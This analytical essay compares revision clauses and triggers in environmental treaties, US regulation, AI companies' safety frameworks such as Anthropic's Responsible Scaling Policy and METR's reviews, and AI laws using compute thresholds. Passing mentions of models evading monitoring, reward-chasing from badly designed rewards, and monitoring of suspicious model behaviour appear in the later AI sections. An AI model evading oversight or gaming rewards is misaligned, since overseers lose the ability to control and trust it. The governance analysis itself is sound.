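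The three-quarters rule also blocks extra protection. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short at Hobart. Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in spring 2027 that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters. Ending it would help the fin whales there more than another vote in the Commission would.

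### Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean

Whereas the whaling ban came after an industry had depleted the whales, nine states and the European Union acted in the central Arctic Ocean before commercial fishing had begun. Ice had made fishing impossible in the waters beyond national control, but it was retreating. The parties signed an agreement in 2018. The Government of Canada's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2018) gives 25 June 2021 as the date the agreement took effect.

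Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* bars parties from letting their vessels fish there commercially except under conservation rules from a recognised fisheries body or interim rules that the parties adopt together. The agreement has an initial term of 16 years.

The agreement also gave the parties two years to set up a joint research programme to find out whether the area has, or might one day have, fish that fleets could catch sustainably, and how fishing would affect the ecosystem. Scientists must meet at least every two years, and at least two months before the parties meet. The parties then use the results to decide whether to start talks on a new fisheries body. They can also allow limited exploratory fishing to gather data.

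The default depends on which decision the parties face.

| Decision | What it needs | Effect of a single objection |
|---|---|---|
| Start talks on a body to manage fishing | Consensus | No talks, and fleets stay out |
| Adopt interim rules that allow fishing | Consensus | No interim rules, and fleets stay out |
| Extend the agreement for another five years | No formal objection | The agreement ends for everyone |

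A party can also withdraw on six months' notice, but the agreement then continues among the others.

During the term, any one party can keep fleets out. As the term runs out, a party that wants to fish gains the stronger position because it can threaten to end the whole agreement. If each of the ten parties had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting at each extension, the first extension would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of going through, and the first two would have a 36 per cent chance of both going through. After an expiry, the parties would still have general duties under the law of the sea, but this agreement's restriction on fishing would end.

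That weakness was part of the bargain. Dialogue Earth's *Landmark Arctic fisheries agreement enters into force* describes the 16-year initial term and five-year extensions as a compromise among the parties' different interests. A state unsure whether the Arctic will have valuable fish may find it easier to sign a ban that it can later end. As of December 2026, the agreement is in its sixth year and its initial term runs until June 2037, so the parties have not yet had to decide whether to extend it.

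### The ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea

In 1993, governments adopted a worldwide ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea by amending the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on waste dumping. The ban took effect on 20 February 1994. Governments had to complete a scientific review within 25 years and then repeat it every 25 years.

The parties finished the first review in September 2016, more than two years before the deadline, and confirmed that the ban would stay, according to IMO's *Governments reaffirm commitment to protect marine environment* (2016). Here too the old terms would have continued if the parties had deadlocked, but the default was never needed. Agreement was probably easier because no large industry was waiting to resume dumping. The long interval between reviews suits a ban that few governments want to reopen, but it would work badly for a disputed one, because evidence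 that arrives soon after one review may not be considered until the next, more than 20 years later.

### The Paris Agreement's stocktake

Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, governments jointly assess their progress every five years in a global stocktake, and the results "inform" the next round of national pledges. Each government writes its own pledge, which is supposed to go further than its last one, but the other parties cannot reject a weak pledge or impose a stronger one.

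The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. Governments agreed that the world was not on track to limit warming to 1.5 °C. They called for tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. The next stocktake is due to finish in 2028.

This design makes it easier for governments to agree on bad news, because agreeing commits none of them to a particular cut. An oil exporter could accept the Dubai text and still decide for itself what to pledge. The stocktake can increase political pressure on a government, but if that fails, the default is whatever the government was already willing to offer.

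### Planned revision in US regulation

A national regulator can revise a rule without the consent of other states, but regular revision is also rare at the national level. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for examples among US federal programmes, mostly in health, safety and the environment. For a programme to qualify, the government had to commit in advance to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the purpose.

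The researchers found 32 candidates, and only five passed. They rejected more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan, or because the plan had led to no substantive changes in the rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

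Planned revision is probably less common than five in 32, because the list consisted of programmes that somebody had already suggested as examples. But the search was informal and may have missed some.

The five programmes cover air-quality standards, transport accident investigation, the monitoring of approved drugs, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. All five separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. Their schedules also depend on funding. Scientists used to review the human nutrition standards about every five years, but the programme lost its core funding in 1995, and they now review a nutrient when enough sponsors agree to pay.

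#### Air-quality standards

The air-quality programme is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years, beginning in 1980. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. The EPA's policy staff then consider whether to recommend a new standard to the head of the agency.

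EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. It completed reviews for particulate matter (fine dust and soot) in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. The old standard stays in force in the meantime, so a delay helps whoever prefers it. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer cycle might be adequate, given the pace of the science, and they may be right. But a legal deadline at least lets outsiders sue when it is missed, an option Japan lacked when the whaling review fell due in 1990.

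McCray and colleagues give several reasons why agencies resist regular reviews. It seems unfair to enforce a rule that may soon change, a reversal can look like weakness, and many agencies barely have the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. Regulated companies may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. Public-interest groups may fear that they would lose to companies with more money if they had to fight over the same rules repeatedly.

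Despite all this, EPA's particulate reviews corrected the choice of what to measure as well as the permitted amount. EPA first limited the total amount of suspended particles. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that particulate controls accounted for about two thirds of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation.

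Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that scientists and their funders have little reason to keep studying a decision that is permanent, but if a review is scheduled, they know when someone will need the results.

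## Triggers in AI companies' safety frameworks and how the frameworks were revised

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, revising its rules far more often than EPA does. A company that writes its own framework can change it without persuading other states or a hostile voting bloc, so it avoids the deadlock that has kept the whaling ban in place. But it can also change the terms because they have become expensive, and outsiders then have to work out whether the evidence or the expense was the real reason.

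### If-then commitments

Most of these frameworks use what Holden Karnofsky called if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. The developer does not have to pay for the safeguards before the danger exists, and people who disagree about how soon it will arrive can still agree on the rule.

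When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained how the original worked. The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to move up a level and protect the model better against misuse and theft. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because the company did not yet know what more capable models would require. Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, adding safeguards that included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

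These capability thresholds are triggers on conditions. When a model reaches one, the developer must add safeguards but does not have to review whether the threshold, the tests or the safeguards were well chosen. A trigger on understanding would require the developer to revise the framework, for instance if a test turned out not to measure the ability it was designed for.

Anthropic once had something close to a pre-agreed trigger for revision. In March 2025 it promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. It moved up to new safeguards two months later, but its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026) has no entry between 14 May 2025 and 10 February 2026. The company may have reconsidered the thresholds internally and left them unchanged. The current policy no longer includes the promise.

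### Nine versions of one policy

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the main changes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; more flexible tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
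| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | A company trust can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic made some of these changes because of what it had learned. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, this ability only prompted more tests, because Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it had first chosen as the trigger did not justify level 3 safeguards. The company also stopped naming its tests in advance because its best tests changed too often.

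It is harder to tell whether other changes were made for convenience. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one area did not establish the safety margin the policy called for. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that rushed tests are worse tests and that the lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be true, but some suspicion is reasonable when a company relaxes requirements it has just failed to meet.

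Version 2.2 narrowed the level 3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic made the change because it thought the danger from weapons came mainly from many users getting around the safeguards, which has little to do with whether an employee could steal the model.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that unconditional promise and separated what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

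The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and the danger that remains. It keeps a public roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. In some circumstances it must give outside reviewers a risk report with few or no redactions and let them publish their assessment.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

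- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biology, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.
- Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
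- No company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The first reason is a real change in understanding. It resembles the Hungarian Academy's problem on the Danube, where the evidence would have come only after the dam was built. The other two are weaker grounds for a revision. Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that it probably could not carry out the later safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. But it did not write down what it would do if that help never came. It deserves some credit for rejecting the option of defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet.

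### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 replaced the unconditional promise with three commitments that depend on other developers. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
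| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall safeguards, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

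If one careless rival is close behind, neither duty to delay applies. This case worried Anthropic most because it thinks a pause by one careful developer could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but the exemption leaves the company free to proceed in a close race, when everyone is under pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

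The second commitment also requires a lot of evidence. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors and a 70 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each one's safeguards. If these chances are independent, its chance of obtaining strong evidence about all five is only 17 per cent (0.7⁵). Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a commitment applies.

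Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to give advance notice, cite new evidence or obtain the Trust's consent, and the same rules apply whether it loosens or tightens the policy. For goals in the roadmap, the company commits only to "strive to avoid" lowering one simply because it cannot reach it.

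### Did Anthropic break its promises?

In the April 2026 blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it did. He writes that people relied on the old policy when they made important decisions, and that abandoning it makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's promises. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old terms. In a second post, he calls version 3.0 a plan of action and "not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

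Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, argued for the rewrite. Mowshowitz summarises his position as being that the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

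Anthropic did not break any rule about amendments, because it had always called the policy a living document and kept the power to change it. Under the definition used here, the policy was never a full commitment, since the company could drop it at will. But, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the promise to pause deserved little credit if readers should have known that Anthropic could withdraw it whenever pausing became costly.

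Karnofsky's argument for flexibility is stronger when it rests on changing evidence than when it rests on competition. A company that finds its tests ambiguous should be able to replace them. But competition was already predictable in 2023, so if a promise would hold only until a rival caught up, the company should have said so from the start.

### The threshold for automated AI research

The most important threshold in the current policy concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. If each model helps to build a better one sooner, every other danger the policy covers could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards.

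Anthropic's earlier threshold was for models that could fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the threshold. The new one, as worded that February, was the point at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

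Readers could take this to mean either twice the progress or twice the researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant progress. The two can differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model later estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Staff may overestimate their gains, but even if they really are 12 times as productive in some tasks, computing power or slow experiments can still limit progress.

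Under Anthropic's version 3.4, the company treats the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also treats the threshold as met if all of the following hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
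2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²).

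The July revision addressed the case where AI help only offsets a slowdown. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, but would now gain 5 without AI help and 10 with it. AI has doubled the pace, but the overall rate is the same as before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. That follows from the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But the slowdown might end, for example if a chip shortage had caused it, and the pace could then jump without the threshold having been met beforehand.

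The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date for the company's models in the next risk report. There is no sign that it changed the result, but Anthropic was redefining the trigger while judging whether it had reached it. A rule with set dates barring changes during an assessment would have removed any doubt about whether the revision affected the result.

### METR's reviews

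METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's judgement three times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from such research as very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the survey's sample too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

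METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report based on that evidence alone. It still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and public experience with Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not automate research in any key field. It is useful for an outside review to identify this kind of problem, because a method that reaches a correct conclusion now can still fail when the risk is higher.

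In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97.

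In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration.

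#### The November estimate

METR's broader assessment came out on 5 November, the same day as that review. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes extracts in which METR estimates that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess as about 80 per cent. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

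The estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had reached double the rate. If we read the interval roughly as a range of probable values, the chance that the true factor was at least 2 is about one half. METR's measure also differs from Anthropic's threshold because it covers well-specified tasks and uses a baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless read the assessment and the policy together as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

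Anthropic's policy does not specify how sure the company must be that it has crossed a threshold before declaring so. If missing a real crossing is five times as bad as declaring one too early, the company should declare a crossing when 5p > 1 − p, where p is the probability that it has crossed. This means declaring whenever p is above one sixth, and an estimate of 1.9 easily meets that standard. If the two errors were equally bad, the decision would be close. The dispute over whether 1.9 or 1.97 counts as 2 is therefore partly about which error would be worse.

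#### Redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that what drove the speed-up was commercially sensitive and that revealing it could show others how to go faster. The second concern is serious, because faster competitors would add to the danger that METR was measuring.

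The public still has to rely on METR's judgement. In the tuna commission, Australian and Japanese scientists can disagree about a catch rate because both have the data, but here METR was the only outside group that saw the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's willingness to contradict the August report also counts in its favour.

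### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

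The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The report concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast is sensible here because a model can be benchmarked only after the research that produced it is finished. Colorado River managers also act on forecasts, and the Bureau of Reclamation publishes its projections for Lake Mead. Anthropic, by contrast, did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts from METR's assessment. An expectation is also easy to adjust in either direction, so a trigger based on one needs more disclosure than a trigger based on a measurement.

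#### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. It brought into play a list of measures that the company plans to take whatever its rivals do:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
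- systematic tests of its models' behaviour and goals
- an internal team or system that finds ways round its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- risk reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer

Anthropic had started some of this work well before November, and had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. A good trigger should encourage early preparation, but because Anthropic had prepared early, the announcement changed little that outsiders could see.

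The industry recommendations for the same threshold are much stricter. They call for a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

It is also unclear whether the November decision triggered the duty to obtain a full outside review. That duty applies when a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. In November the company concluded that its overall progress had crossed the threshold, but it did not conclude that Mythos 5.2 had. The competitor commitments use the same term, although the first also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop". A drafter could have avoided this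 uncertainty by tying all the consequences to the same event.

Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review whether or not a model is highly capable. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. After the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

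### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, according to Anthropic. Both also link dangerous abilities to safeguards, but their approaches to revision differ.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two main capability levels. A model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

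OpenAI's clause is a real reopening clause, with a trigger, a response and limits. The trigger is a change in conditions, since it depends on what a rival does and not on whether OpenAI misunderstood the danger. OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, and the clause's purpose is to permit looser requirements. Under Anthropic's second competitor commitment, by contrast, strong safeguards at other companies oblige Anthropic to do at least as well. A single careless developer can weaken both commitments, by giving OpenAI a reason to relax its requirements and by releasing Anthropic from its duty to match the other companies.

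Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on a scheduled review, with an update at least once a year. The company published the first version in May 2024 and two more in February and September 2025. A yearly review ensures that somebody looks at the framework even if no model crosses a threshold. But AI can change a lot in a year, and, as the whaling ban showed, requiring a review does not determine what the reviewers must change.

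In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

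Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to specify a capability at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. The lack of a systematic search matters most for revision, because a company that looks only for the dangers already on its list is unlikely to discover that the list is wrong. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and cover what the companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a vague document can score low. However, outsiders have little else besides the document to hold a company to.

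## Revision clauses in AI law and in proposals to pace AI development

A government can hold a developer to terms the developer could otherwise drop, but because laws are slow to change, those terms are then hard to update as AI advances. The EU, California and New York all use a threshold of training computation to identify the most powerful AI models, but they differ in who may change that threshold.

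### Who can change the number

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The same article requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. This is close to a trigger on understanding, since the drafters named two developments they expected to make the threshold outdated.

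The Commission makes the change by a delegated act, adopting the new number after consulting national experts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the number takes effect, and no country has to ratify it. The default therefore favours revision once the Commission has decided to act, but it has no deadline for deciding.

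A poorly chosen compute threshold also matters less in the EU than it might elsewhere, because the Commission can depart from it for individual models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

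The Commission must also consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and it must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The Commission's AI Office can have the code updated without an amendment to the Act, so the technical detail can change faster than the legal duties.

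In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger for applying the rules on high-risk AI uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies would have had to comply some months after the Commission found that technical standards were ready, and in any case by December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to keep the two dates and drop the trigger. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the rules will then apply even if the standards aren't ready.

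California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the law's definitions. The department can't change the threshold itself, because that requires the legislature to pass a bill and the governor to sign it.

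SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The justification does not have to cite new evidence, so a developer could probably justify a change by saying that its competitors are ahead.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, and changing that number would normally take another bill because it is written into the statute. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that will publish yearly reports.

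### How training compute drifts

Compute (the total computation that goes into training) is a convenient indicator. The developer knows it roughly before training starts, and an auditor can check it against records of chip use. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that needs C₀ operations now will need

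C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Suppose legislators choose 10^26 because models with some worrying ability take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and g is 3. A year later such a model needs only 10^26 and is no longer above the line. A revision that takes six months leaves the number too high by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3), and a new statute that takes two years leaves it too high by a factor of 9.

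A compute threshold can also cover too many models, because as chips get cheaper, more companies will train unremarkable models above it. Whether the threshold should then rise depends on the law's purpose. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, which suggests a threshold that rises with the frontier. A law aimed at a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls over time.

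Evidence of the downward drift came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN noted that an Anthropic co-founder had confirmed that this included the later stages of training. Another user replied that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may still have used more.

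If Anthropic has trained even one model using more than 10^26 operations, California still treats it as a frontier developer and requires it to publish a framework. But it must publish a report on a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold, so a model could be among the best in the world and be exempt. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of the best models.

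The disclosure is also awkward for Anthropic's own policy proposals. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. If Congress had copied California's threshold, most of that year's Claude models would have been exempt.

### Would another measure drift less?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that it has not seen, its loss is

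L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right next piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss for the same compute, so this measure registers the gains that a compute threshold misses.

However, developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家 reports the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lower loss and higher scores are better.

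| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a similar gap over a longer period, with GPT-5.2 hardly better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He adds that scores depend on how each company splits up text and which data it uses, so they are hard to compare between companies.

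Kaplan also warned that developers might respond to a limit by gaming the measure or by relying more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several indicators, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. That seems right, but each added indicator is one more thing for the parties to argue about, and none is as easy to verify as compute. A regulator might do best to keep a low compute threshold for deciding which models must be examined, and use the other indicators to decide what happens to those models.

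### Proposals to slow the frontier

Laws like California's mostly require developers to disclose information. In 2026, people in the industry began asking for a stronger measure they called pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast AI becomes more capable. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing but did not say when to use them. Four months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still complained of pacing that "no one knows what that means".

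*Coordinated pausing*, an older paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme with a trigger, a response and a release condition, whereas the proposals of 2026 tend to have only some of these. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause too. They analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

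#### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delays

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek international coordination, including with China. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

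In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation. Two of them work as triggers:

- After a company trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait before using that model to make future models more capable. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.
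- The government would block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that an agency would set these thresholds and that Amodei suggested no values.

These two rules have opposite defaults. Under the first, the company can go ahead when the waiting period ends unless the agency intervenes, while under the second it has to stop at a capability threshold until somebody is satisfied about safety. A slow or underfunded agency would therefore weaken the first rule but delay development under the second. "Significantly greater" also needs a definition, for the same reason that a "significant decline" in salmon did.

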